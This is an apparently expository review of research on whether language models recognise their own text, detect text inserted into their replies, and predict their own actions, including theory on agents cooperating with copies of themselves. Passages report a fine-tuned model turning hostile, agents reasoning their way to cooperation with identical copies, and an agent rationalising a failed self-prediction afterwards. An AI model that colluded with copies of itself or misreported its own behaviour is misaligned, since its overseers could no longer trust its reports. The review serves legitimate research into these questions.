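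Greater certainty after its own words also does not show that a model follows the intervention rule, which requires it to discount those words as evidence. A model that has written "blood type AB" can reasonably be more certain about how its sentence will continue, because it will write the rest, but it should be no more certain about the patient. Next-token entropy does not separate these two kinds of certainty, so the result shows that the model responds to authorship, but not that it draws the right inferences from it.

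### Recognition without feedback

The Olmo 3 developers released versions of the 32-billion-weight model from each stage of training, so G. and Lindsey could look for when the gap appears. The *Olmo 3* report describes where the reasoning version's training text came from.

| Stage | Source of the training text | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in other formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mainly existing documents | No gap | No gap |
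| Supervised fine-tuning | Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Lower entropy than on others' text | Higher entropy than on others' text |
| Preference training | Better responses from Qwen3 32B, worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own scored samples | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

The gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning and spread to the other formats during preference training, although the model wrote none of the responses used in either stage. Reinforcement learning, the one stage that trained the model on its own responses, only widened the gap.

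This counts against the view that only feedback produces self-recognition. In Kulveit's example, a person watching security cameras finds themselves on the screens by waving. Olmo had done nothing equivalent, since its outputs had not affected anything it learned from, but it was already more certain on its own text than on other models'. The kind of recognition G. and Lindsey measured therefore does not need feedback. Feedback may still strengthen recognition or change its form, and they leave open that on-policy training could produce a different kind.

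The result does not refute the no-incentive argument, because recognising its own text would not have lowered the model's loss on QwQ's responses. If the gap reflects recognition, the ability arose as a by-product. Even reinforcement learning does little to reward a model for learning the style of its own writing, because the model normally writes its whole reply during such training, and the marker that opens the assistant's turn already identifies that text as its own.

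G. and Lindsey suggest that two other features of post-training may matter more than who wrote the text. Developers select responses for quality, and they train the model only on the assistant's side of a conversation. This sets the assistant apart from every other character the network can predict.

The comparison also left out text from QwQ and DeepSeek R1, Olmo's main teachers, which makes the result harder to interpret. If Olmo were as certain on QwQ's answers as on its own, its apparent self-recognition would be recognition of the style it had learned to imitate. This is a real possibility, since fine-tuning on Claude's answers can lead a model to call itself Claude. If Olmo were more certain on its own answers than on its teachers', the gap would reflect something particular to Olmo, such as the ways its imitation falls short.

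### Surprise and the cascade

To explain how a model could recognise its own text without training on it, G. and Lindsey turned to surprise. They gave a model a fixed context, added one token from its list of predictions, and measured how its entropy changed. By choosing tokens at 20 different ranks, from the likeliest to quite unlikely ones, they could vary the surprise while keeping the context the same. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

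ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

H is the entropy before the added token, ΔH is the change in entropy after it, and S is the token's surprise. The fraction (S − H)/H measures how far the token's surprise was above or below its expected value, H. If a were 0.3, β were zero and H were 1 nat, a token with a surprise of 2 would raise the entropy by 0.3, and one with a surprise of 0.5 would lower it by 0.15.

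The value of a was similar for the base model on web text, the post-trained model on web text, and the post-trained model at the start of a chat reply. But β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in chat. When the post-trained model starts a reply, its entropy drops even if the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

G. and Lindsey then tested whether the internal record of surprise causes these changes. They averaged the model's internal activity over tokens with similar surprise, then pushed the activity towards one of these averages while the model was running. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. The model also has an internal record of its own entropy, but pushing along that record over a range of nearly one nat moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text.

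From this they propose a cascade. Fine-tuning makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so the tokens it writes there usually have low surprise. The mechanism inherited from the base model responds by lowering entropy further, which makes the next tokens even less surprising. Another model's text contains more surprising tokens, which interrupt the cascade.

The cascade can explain why supervised fine-tuning on other models' text was enough, and why the gap first appeared only in the assistant's turn. It does not explain why preference training extended the gap to text outside that turn. It also leaves the fall in entropy unexplained when a model samples from its own unaltered probabilities. The model's average surprise then equals its entropy, so the term containing a averages zero and the fall has to come from β, which G. and Lindsey measured in chat only at the first position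 of a reply. They offer the cascade as a possibility and say that they have no clear mechanism for their central findings.

If the cascade is the whole explanation, the network needs no representation of itself, only a running record of how well it has been predicting, which base models already have. A further result suggests that the cascade is not the whole explanation. G. and Lindsey replaced the assistant's turns in conversations with Llama with text by a small Qwen model, keeping the format the same. The internal directions that encoded surprise and entropy in the altered conversations were nearly at right angles to those in the originals. A single running record of surprise would not obviously need separate codes for the model's own text and another's.

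### Claims of authorship

Earlier research asked models which texts they had written. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave each model pairs of news summaries, one written by that model and the other by a person or a different model. GPT-4 picked its own 73.5 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 examples brought GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90 per cent. Models that became better at recognising their own summaries also came to rate them more highly. But when GPT-4 was shown one summary at a time and asked whether it had written it, it answered "no" for almost all of them, including its own. Panickssery and colleagues used "self" only to mean that the same network wrote and judged the text, and did not claim that the models represented themselves.

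Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that low surprise explains the preference. They measured it with perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than human judges did, and to about the same degree whether or not the responses were their own. If so, a model favours its own text only because that text is usually the least surprising to it. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference.

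Low surprise does not explain claims of authorship as well as it explains preference. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tested whether a fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model could tell its own texts from human ones when shown one text at a time. The model did better than chance on three of four collections, with accuracies from 57 to 66 per cent, while its base version scored about 50 per cent on all four. The model barely used perplexity, a measure of surprise. In tests with pairs of texts, the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's choice was never above 0.16, and in most cases the model would have done better by relying on perplexity alone.

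The model relied partly on length to recognise its own writing. When Ackerman and Panickssery cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its writing from people's, but barely from other chat models'. It may therefore have been recognising the style of chatbots in general.

They also found a direction in the model's internal activity that controls whether it claims to have written a text. Adding it made the model claim every text, subtracting it made the model deny every text, and removing it reduced claims of authorship from about 50 per cent to under 30. The texts that most activated it were cheerful and conversational. In the base model too, this direction was more active on text written by the chat model than on human text, but it did not affect the base model's answers. The network could therefore already distinguish the two kinds of text, and post-training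 seems to have connected that distinction to the idea of "me".

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) gives the most direct evidence against the low-surprise account. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled its one-sentence summaries as its own with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88. Its entropy was very low on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, because it had memorised them, but it almost never labelled them as its own.

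G. then had the model write summaries while playing 22 different characters and asked it, in its ordinary assistant role, which ones it had written. In a smaller panel of ten characters, it claimed the librarian's summaries with probability 0.89 and the pirate's with probability 0.05, although the same network had written both. It was also about as likely to claim summaries by its own base model as summaries it had written itself. Its answers seem to depend on whether the assistant could have written a text rather than on whether this network did.

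Across the 22 characters, the assistant claimed to have written a character's text less often the more its entropy on that text exceeded the character's own (correlation −0.81). This measure no longer predicted the model's claims when it judged texts while playing a distinctive character, such as a dragon. The best predictor then was how far the dragon's entropy on the text fell below what the assistant's would have been. G. suggests that the model compares two hypotheses, that its current character wrote the text or that the assistant did, because the assistant is the only alternative it can always represent. He did not identify the circuit that would do this. A rule based on these measures predicted the answers of characters not used to fit it only moderately well (correlation 0.47).

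Models from several developers do badly when asked directly about authorship. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a given text, and most were less accurate than a baseline of 90 per cent. When they had to pick the author from a list of ten models, their accuracy was close to chance. But a network can contain more information about authorship than appears in its answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to distinguish the models' own news summaries from human ones, and the classifier worked about equally well at almost every layer after the first.

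### Text put into a model's reply

Users can sometimes write the beginning of a model's reply, called a prefill, and have the model continue it. If the model had already planned a reply, it might detect that the prefill doesn't match the plan.

G. and Lindsey first looked for such decisions. They asked Llama 50 times to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and did the same for seven other subjects, such as a sport and a philosopher. The post-trained version repeatedly chose one or a few topics for each subject, while the base version's answers varied much more. A narrow range of answers does not by itself show that the model has a plan, because it could be biased toward certain topics without planning to choose them.

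They then prefilled replies with words such as "Haggis is", which follow naturally from "Describe haggis" but less so from the open question about a food. For all eight subjects, the post-trained model's entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher after the open question than after the direct request. This fits the idea that the model had settled on something else and that the prefill conflicted with it. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a choice that the model would otherwise have left open.

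The model could also report prefills when asked. G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50 per cent chance that someone else had written the start of its reply, and asked for a verdict after it had finished. In five topics where short prefills were reliably detectable, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. G. and Lindsey then replaced what the model had stored about the user's question with what it would have stored for "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse change made the model say that replies it had written freely were prefilled. Both changes worked even if G. and Lindsey made them only when the model started to analyse its finished reply.

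This timing suggests that the model makes the comparison when a verdict is required, whereas its entropy responds throughout the reply. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the change into two parts, one along the internal directions for surprise and entropy and one at right angles to them. The first part did not change the verdict, and the second reproduced the whole effect. The verdict therefore does not depend on the mechanism that links surprise to entropy. This may explain why Wataoka and colleagues found that perplexity matters for preference, while Ackerman and Panickssery found that it matters little for claims of authorship.

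But changing the stored question changes more than the model's intention. If the model now represents the question as "Describe haggis" and its reply is about pizza, it could conclude that something is wrong without remembering any plan. An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is better evidence of a stored intention. Researchers put a random word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, and the model usually said afterwards that the word was an accident. The model said this less often if they had added the word's internal representation to its activity before the reply, but adding it afterwards made no difference.

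The separation between mechanisms may also depend on the question the model is asked. G. found that pushing Llama's activity along an entropy direction did change its answers about who wrote a summary. Llama claimed to have written nearly every summary at one extreme and almost none at the other. The effect came mainly from pushing on the tokens before the summary. Pushing only on the summary's tokens, in either direction, made Llama deny writing its own text.

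Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models on questions about trivial preferences, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. They inserted text that argued for the option a model normally rejects. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. With the most effective prompt, it detected 95 per cent of the insertions placed in its reasoning. Models often returned to their usual preference without reporting anything wrong. Across models, detecting an insertion and resisting it were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Mismatched style mainly affected detection, while mismatched preference mainly affected resistance.

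Their tests on longer tasks show that a model can easily seem to recognise its own work when it is relying on other clues. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim programming work as their own when it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all such work, including most of its own successes. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the tags changed its answers substantially.

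### A character or a self

Even reliable self-recognition could belong to a character that the network plays. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, the assistant is such a character, and each post-training example is evidence about what that character is like. A network trained to write insecure code without being asked may become hostile in unrelated conversations, because hostile people are more likely to write such code. The hostility does not appear if the training prompts ask for insecure code, much as praising a child for playing a bully on stage does not teach the child to bully.

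In its strictest form, this view implies that the network remains a neutral simulator after post-training, running the assistant as an operating system runs a program, and that post-training creates no new self. The view at the other extreme is that the network has its own goals and only plays the assistant. An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Marks and colleagues are undecided about how much of a model's behaviour the assistant explains.

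G.'s results on authorship fit the persona selection model well. The network denied writing text that it had produced as a pirate, so "me" in its answers seems to refer to the assistant. The assistant's special role in other characters' judgements also makes sense if post-training mainly shaped the assistant. That the network can recognise prefills fits too, since a well-drawn character would know what it was about to say.

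The comparison of five models that all played a pirate fits less well with the view that recognition belongs to the character. Every model had the same character, but each was more certain on text that its own network had written. A defender of this view could plausibly reply that each network writes its pirate differently, as two novelists would, but then part of the signal comes from the network and not from the character. Olmo's gap also spread to plain text and the user's turn, which is unexpected if recognition belongs to a character who appears only in the assistant's turn.

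Marks and colleagues report something similar. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. Claude completed the message with the coin landing on the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and on the poisoning request 1 per cent of the time. Over many such messages, the base model gave each result a probability of about one half. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected the network's predictions of the user's words. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, or that the network itself has acquired the preferences.

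Post-training adds some new internal features, although they made up less than one per cent of the total in one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite. Some respond to the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, and others to questions about the model's emotions. Outside a conversation, the network still behaves much like a base model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat markers, it continued the text as part of a programming file instead of writing a poem.

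## Agents that predict their own actions

A language model that works as an agent determines much of what it reads next. A coding agent looking for the cause of a crash, for example, might run the program, read the error message, edit a file and run the program again. The second error message depends on the edit, so the agent can predict it better by taking its own change into account. After a few hundred steps, most of the agent's input consists of its own actions and their results.

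Long tasks give an agent further reasons to predict itself. Before it deletes a working version of a program, it should consider how likely it is to finish the replacement. If its earlier text will drop out of its input, it can save notes, but these help only if it later looks for them and understands them. It may also work alongside other agents that run on the same neural network and tend to behave as it does, so predicting itself can help it predict them.

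Feedback within a single task doesn't change a network's weights, so it only lets the network use abilities it already has. Reinforcement learning on such tasks updates the weights, so it can favour networks that predict their own actions well.

### Planning by predicting oneself

The theory of agents that predict their own actions grew out of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates those weights by Bayes' rule. It then searches all its possible future actions for the best plan. Because AIXI plans its actions, it never predicts them.

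Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of this search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one model that predicts what the environment will return and another that predicts which action the agent itself will take. After a history h, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = expected reward if the agent takes a now and afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts.

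The agent always chooses an action that, by its own estimate, is at least as good as the one its self-model predicts. That action becomes part of the history the self-model learns from, so the self-model comes to predict better actions. The next time the agent estimates Q, it assumes that better actions will follow.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI if certain assumptions hold. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

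One assumption is that the possibilities in Self-AIXI's self-model include the way Self-AIXI actually chooses. This is hard to arrange because an agent that reasons about a whole class of programs is usually more complex than any program in the class. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) solves the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

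The other assumption concerns actions the agent has never tried, and Wyeth objects that it nearly assumes the conclusion. His example is an agent that swims very well and wants to cross from one island to another. Once in the water, it could also choose to sink. If it isn't sure that it would choose to swim, it may never jump in, and so never learn whether it would.

The same trap can occur in the card game in which three diamonds always win. If Self-AIXI's self-model predicts random moves after the first, opening with a diamond seems to win only a quarter of the time and opening with a heart half the time, so the agent opens with a heart. It may do this in every game and never learn that it would have followed a diamond with two more. The model that Douglas and colleagues studied escaped the trap because it sampled its moves from its predictions, and so sometimes opened with a diamond.

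*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repairs the proof by making Self-AIXI sometimes act at random. Suppose it picks a random card on 10 per cent of its moves. It then opens with a diamond in 5 per cent of games and plays each later card correctly 95 per cent of the time. Once the self-model has learned these frequencies, the agent values an opening diamond at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and prefers it. Random moves are riskier in settings such as deep water, where a single one could be fatal.

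An agent that trusts its own plans can get into trouble when it fails to carry them out. Wyeth gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms corrupts its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering those rooms because it would trust its plan to behave properly each time. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn that it acts badly there and stay out.

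Self-prediction is useful when an agent's later behaviour may differ from its present plan, which is common for language models. For example, Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes. An agent that could predict this might check its work earlier or start a new context.

### One model of the agent and its world

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself and its environment are separate, so it learns only about itself from its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines these beliefs. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a complete description of how the agent acts and how everything around it responds. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it is also uncertain which program it is running.

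Let w(λ) be the agent's belief in universe λ, h the history so far, a its next action and e what it then observes. It updates twice per step:

w(λ | h, a) ∝ w(λ | h) × λ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, e) ∝ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

The agent first treats its own action as evidence about the universe, then does the same with the observation it receives. Meulemans and colleagues compare this to language models, which also use a single network to predict both their own actions and the observations that follow. If the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions about both its surroundings and itself become accurate over time.

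Joint beliefs can also help the agent predict others. Suppose it considers 1,000 equally likely programs for itself and the same 1,000 for another agent. If it treats the two as unrelated, the true pair has a prior probability of one in a million, and the theory limits its total excess loss to 13.8 nats. If it knows that both run the same program, the prior probability rises to one in a thousand and the limit falls to 6.9 nats. These are upper limits, so the actual reduction in loss may be smaller. But averaged over the universes it considers possible, an agent with joint beliefs never predicts worse than one that splits the same beliefs into separate parts.

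Evidence about itself could lower an agent's prediction loss. If the agent has already seen how it responds to an insult, it needs less evidence to predict how a copy of itself will respond. But a network could get the same benefit by detecting that two speakers in a transcript behave alike, without representing that it is one of them.

An agent that knows how it will act doesn't necessarily use that knowledge to choose its actions. In the theory, an agent that can plan its entire future doesn't use its self-model when choosing an action. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead, which is the more realistic case, needs its self-model to estimate what happens after those steps.

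### Playing against a copy

Joint beliefs matter most when an agent meets a copy of itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they each get 3 points, and if both defect, they each get 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Let q be the chance that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. The expected scores are

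cooperate: 3q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

defect: 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating scores better when 7q is greater than 5, which means q must be above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An agent certain that it faces an exact copy expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which raise the threshold to 75 per cent.

They also show how two copies could start to cooperate without being told that they are copies. The agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each initially thinks the other is probably an unrelated agent, so both defect. Every round in which they make the same choice is evidence that they are copies.

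For example, suppose each agent starts with a 10 per cent belief that the other is a copy, and that half of the policies that have defected so far would stop in any given round. After three rounds of mutual defection, this belief is 47 per cent, and after four it is 64 per cent. With these payoffs, cooperation becomes the better choice once the belief passes 50 per cent, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. But if each agent had also started with a 20 per cent belief that the other, if not a copy, follows a policy of always defecting, their belief in a copy would never rise above 36 per cent, and they would defect forever.

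The starting belief can therefore decide the outcome. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it should favour similar agents, because a universe with two identical agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents. Wyeth finds that with a reflective oracle, joint and separate beliefs differ only by a constant factor, and thinks the choice between them matters surprisingly little. These views are compatible. Experience can overcome a constant factor in many situations, but the agents that defect forever never get the evidence they would need to overcome it.

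### When an action is evidence

This appears to contradict the intervention rule, under which a model should learn nothing from having taken an action. Meulemans and colleagues deliberately keep the first of the two updates above, which that rule leaves out.

The conflict disappears because an action is evidence about a separate fact only if the two have a real common cause. In the game with the prize and the frog, the model in effect tossed a coin to choose a box, and nothing connected the coin to the prize. In the twin game, the same program produces both choices, so either choice is evidence about the other.

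An agent with an accurate model of how it chooses can therefore condition on its actions without deluding itself, since self-delusion, on this view, is a false belief about oneself. Suppose a player in the prize game assigns probability c to the chooser knowing where the prize is. After opening a box, it should expect the prize with probability c + (1 − c)/2. This probability is 1 for a model that has seen only experts (c = 1) and 1/2 for a model that correctly treats its choice as a guess (c = 0), and the intervention rule also gives 1/2. A model that starts at c = 0.9 expects a prize 95 per cent of the time, but finding a single frog reduces c to zero, because an informed player would never find one.

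A common cause doesn't make an agent's choice evidence about another agent's choice if the first agent already knows what that cause implies. Two copies of a language model share their weights, but each draws its tokens separately. If a model knows that it cooperates 70 per cent of the time, its copy will cooperate with probability 0.7 whatever the model itself draws. The model's own choice therefore adds no information about its copy's, and defecting scores better.

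Now suppose the model knows only that its rate of cooperation is either 95 or 5 per cent, with equal probability. If it draws "cooperate", the chance that its copy does too is 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.91, well above 5/7. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent were equally likely, that chance would be 2/3, which is slightly too low. A model learns less about its copies from its own actions the better it can predict those actions.

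Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should choose an action because of what the action indicates. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, so it favours cooperating with a copy. Causal decision theory considers only what an action brings about, so it recommends defecting, since neither player's choice affects the other's. Meulemans and colleagues take the evidential side, arguing that treating a choice as an intervention from outside makes sense only for an agent that is separate from the world it models. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that one way of defining Self-AIXI's estimates would make it follow a kind of causal decision theory. The two theories differ about which action to choose, but under both, an agent that has just cooperated should expect its copy to have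 cooperated too.

An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can get stuck in one way of behaving. It might believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never depart from that behaviour, so it would never discover that the belief is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of behaving, some set of such beliefs would keep an agent from ever departing from it.

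### Actions as beliefs that make themselves true

In the theories described so far, an agent predicts its actions and then chooses them by some other means. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* treats predicting and choosing as the same thing. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. For example, if a person's arm reliably carries out the prediction "I grab that glass of water", that prediction is an action.

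The essay defines a goal as a belief that the predictor considers probable and whose truth depends on the predictor's actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal for someone who expects to drink the water. "The sun will rise" is probable, but it isn't a goal because nothing the person does affects it. "I will freeze" isn't a goal either, because the person doesn't expect it to happen, even though it depends on what they do.

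It can be hard to tell an action from its consequences. The belief "I will be hydrated" also makes itself true if it leads the person to drink, but being hydrated isn't something a person does. The essay proposes counting as actions only the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs through which all the predictor's other beliefs affect its body, or whatever else carries out its decisions. This excludes the belief about hydration, which moves the arm only through the belief about grabbing the glass. The proposal helps, but several sets may be equally small. For example, "I grab the glass" seems interchangeable with "I close my fingers around the glass."

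The definition may also include too much. People who expect to blush sometimes blush because they expect it, though blushing isn't normally an action.

Long-term goals are a problem for a different reason. Most Olympic champions presumably did not start out thinking they would probably win a medal, so under this definition winning one wasn't yet their goal. The essay suggests that such people are so strongly biased towards this belief that their other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, adjust to fit it.

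An agent that acts by predicting its own actions seems to need some bias even for simple actions. "I grab the glass" and "I leave the glass alone" would each come true if the agent believed it, so both are fixed points, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either. In active inference, fixed expectations supply the preference.

If the definition applied to single tokens, every token a base model generates would count as an action, because sampling from the model's probabilities automatically makes them come true. The essay avoids this by restricting the definition to predictors that represent their own beliefs. The definition therefore applies more naturally to a statement such as "I will run the tests next", which an agent writes several steps ahead and may not carry out.

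### What language-model agents do in loops

The mathematical agents above update their beliefs exactly, over one continuous lifetime. Language models learn from separate pieces of text by small changes to their weights, and Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem whether such training can come close to the predictions in their theory. Experiments with real agents are therefore needed to find out how much of the theory applies to them.

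Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no task and recorded what they did. He ran six models from four companies three times each. Every run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's final output in each cycle became part of its input in the next. The agents could also save notes and send messages to a human operator.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project, such as designing a search algorithm inspired by ants. In the other 11 it investigated itself, through experiments in four runs and philosophy in seven. The models differed consistently, with GPT-5 and o3 choosing projects in all six of their runs and Claude Opus 4.1 choosing philosophy in all three of its runs.

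The agents had no task, but their prompt encouraged self-reference by describing each one as an autonomous agent that exists in cycles, has a lasting memory and leaves private notes for itself. A model could write more text like this by drawing on the many stories and essays about thinking machines in its training text. Szeider thinks training text explains the behaviour better than real self-awareness does.

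One run included a test of self-prediction. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to send the operator a message about predictability in complex systems. Instead, it began by reading its saved description of itself. It then explained that consulting this description first was consistent with its nature, and decided to predict only the general type of its next action. The agent gave this explanation after the prediction had failed, so it isn't evidence that the agent can predict its own actions. A single failure is also weak evidence of how well the model predicts itself in general.

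A correct forecast would also have been hard to interpret. The agent's earlier messages were still in its input, so it could have made the prediction true by reading it and following it. That would have been useful, and it would have made the prediction an action in the essay's sense, but a model can follow a written plan without having known in advance what it would do.

Agents can also be trained directly to predict the results of their actions. In reinforcement learning for tool use, developers usually leave the tool's replies out of the loss, so the agent learns about the effects of its actions only as far as that helps it earn rewards. Meulemans and colleagues observe that such training typically uses the pretrained model only as a starting point and doesn't use its predictions to choose actions.

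Some newer methods have the model predict the replies too. Meta's Code World Model, released in September 2025, learned partly from records of Python programs running and of agents working in software environments. The following month, researchers at Meta and Ohio State University introduced a method called early experience. At various points in an expert's demonstration, the agent tries other actions and then trains to predict what each one led to. Across eight environments, agents trained this way generally did better than agents that only imitated the expert.

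Early experience includes cases that recordings of experts leave out, such as the frog in the wrong box. This training directly rewards an influence model, because representing an action's effects lowers the loss on the reply that follows.

The influence model doesn't have to be about the agent itself, though. A command that deletes a file has the same effect whoever types it, so the network can learn what commands do without representing that it issued them. The agent's own attempts determine which commands it learns about. Later effects, however, depend on what the agent does next. For example, whether a program rewritten from scratch will work depends on how well the agent writes the rest of it. Predicting the reply to one command at a time gives the agent little reason to learn how well it will do that.

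## Testing whether a model has a self-model

Self-prediction is the easiest part of a self-model to test, because researchers can ask a model what it would do and then see what it does. It is harder to show that a correct prediction comes from the model's knowledge of itself. The model could also predict itself well because most AI assistants behave alike, or because the question reveals the answer.

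### Forecasting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about small features of the answers they would give to prompts. For example, suppose a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask what the second character of its completion would be, and the correct answer is "u". The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning.

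Before fine-tuning, the models were poor at predicting their own behaviour. GPT-4o was right 32.6 per cent of the time, not much better than always giving the most common answer to each type of question. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, it was right 49.4 per cent of the time on kinds of prompt it had not trained on. Llama 70B improved from 26.4 to 48.5 per cent.

Binder and colleagues then trained each model on the same number of examples of the other's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted its own correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers correctly 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 49.4 per cent for GPT-4o itself. Since each model beat the other at predicting itself, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o also didn't get much better at predicting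 Llama after the first 10,000 examples. Not every model showed the advantage in predicting itself, though, and for GPT-3.5 it was only 0.8 percentage points.

Further results suggest that the models used more than their training examples. The examples gave only the most likely answer to each question, but the models also learned how likely the alternatives were. If a model asked to name an animal outputs "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict a 70 per cent chance that the second letter is "a". Training on its own behaviour reduced Llama's average error on these predictions from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, still had an average error of 21.3 points.

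In the other experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. The network would work out "Fuji" in its earlier layers and pick out the word's second letter in later ones. This would explain why the forecasts changed along with the behaviour, and why models failed when the answer depended on a long output, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

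If this is right, the experiment detects only a limited kind of self-prediction. The network finds the likely continuation of a text as it always does, then reports a feature of that continuation. It doesn't have to represent the continuation as its own, and a different network that continues texts in the same way could do equally well.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a related objection. Every model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it may predict itself best for that reason alone. They compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting weights. For two sentences S₁ and S₂, a model's direct preference is

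ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They measured each model's stated preference by asking it which of two sentences was better English and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own.

A model with special access to its own preferences should predict them better than it predicts those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. On grammar, the correlations between models' statements and preferences never exceeded 0.25, and the more similar two models were, the better one model's statements predicted the other's preferences. The result was the same when models chose between two possible next words. The models answered the questions well enough that misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the failure.

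Song and colleagues' result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues', because Binder's models needed training before they could predict themselves and Song's models received none. But it does show that Binder's experiment should have included a near twin of Llama. If the twin, trained on Llama's answers, predicted them as well as Llama did, then Llama's advantage over GPT-4o would come from a way of processing text that Llama and its twin share, not from anything specific to Llama.

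### Forecasting the effect of an edit

A model that predicted itself well would also predict when a change to its prompt would change its answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests models on this task and eight related ones, such as estimating how likely the model is to answer correctly. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. When a short misleading statement was added to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Asked separately whether the addition would change their answer, both models predicted that it would not.

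Raw accuracy is a poor measure of this ability. If edits change a model's answer only 5 per cent of the time, it can score 95 per cent by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that uses only how often each outcome occurs. By this measure, current models have some skill but make many errors, and the most capable models do not always score highest.

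Models may predict their own behaviour from what people usually do, as one error by Claude Opus 4.7 illustrates. The model had to estimate the probability that its solution to a programming problem would use any of a list of built-in functions. It answered 92 per cent, reasoning that one of them, max(), was the usual choice. Only one of its five solutions used any function on the list. The model seems to have based its estimate on what programmers usually do.

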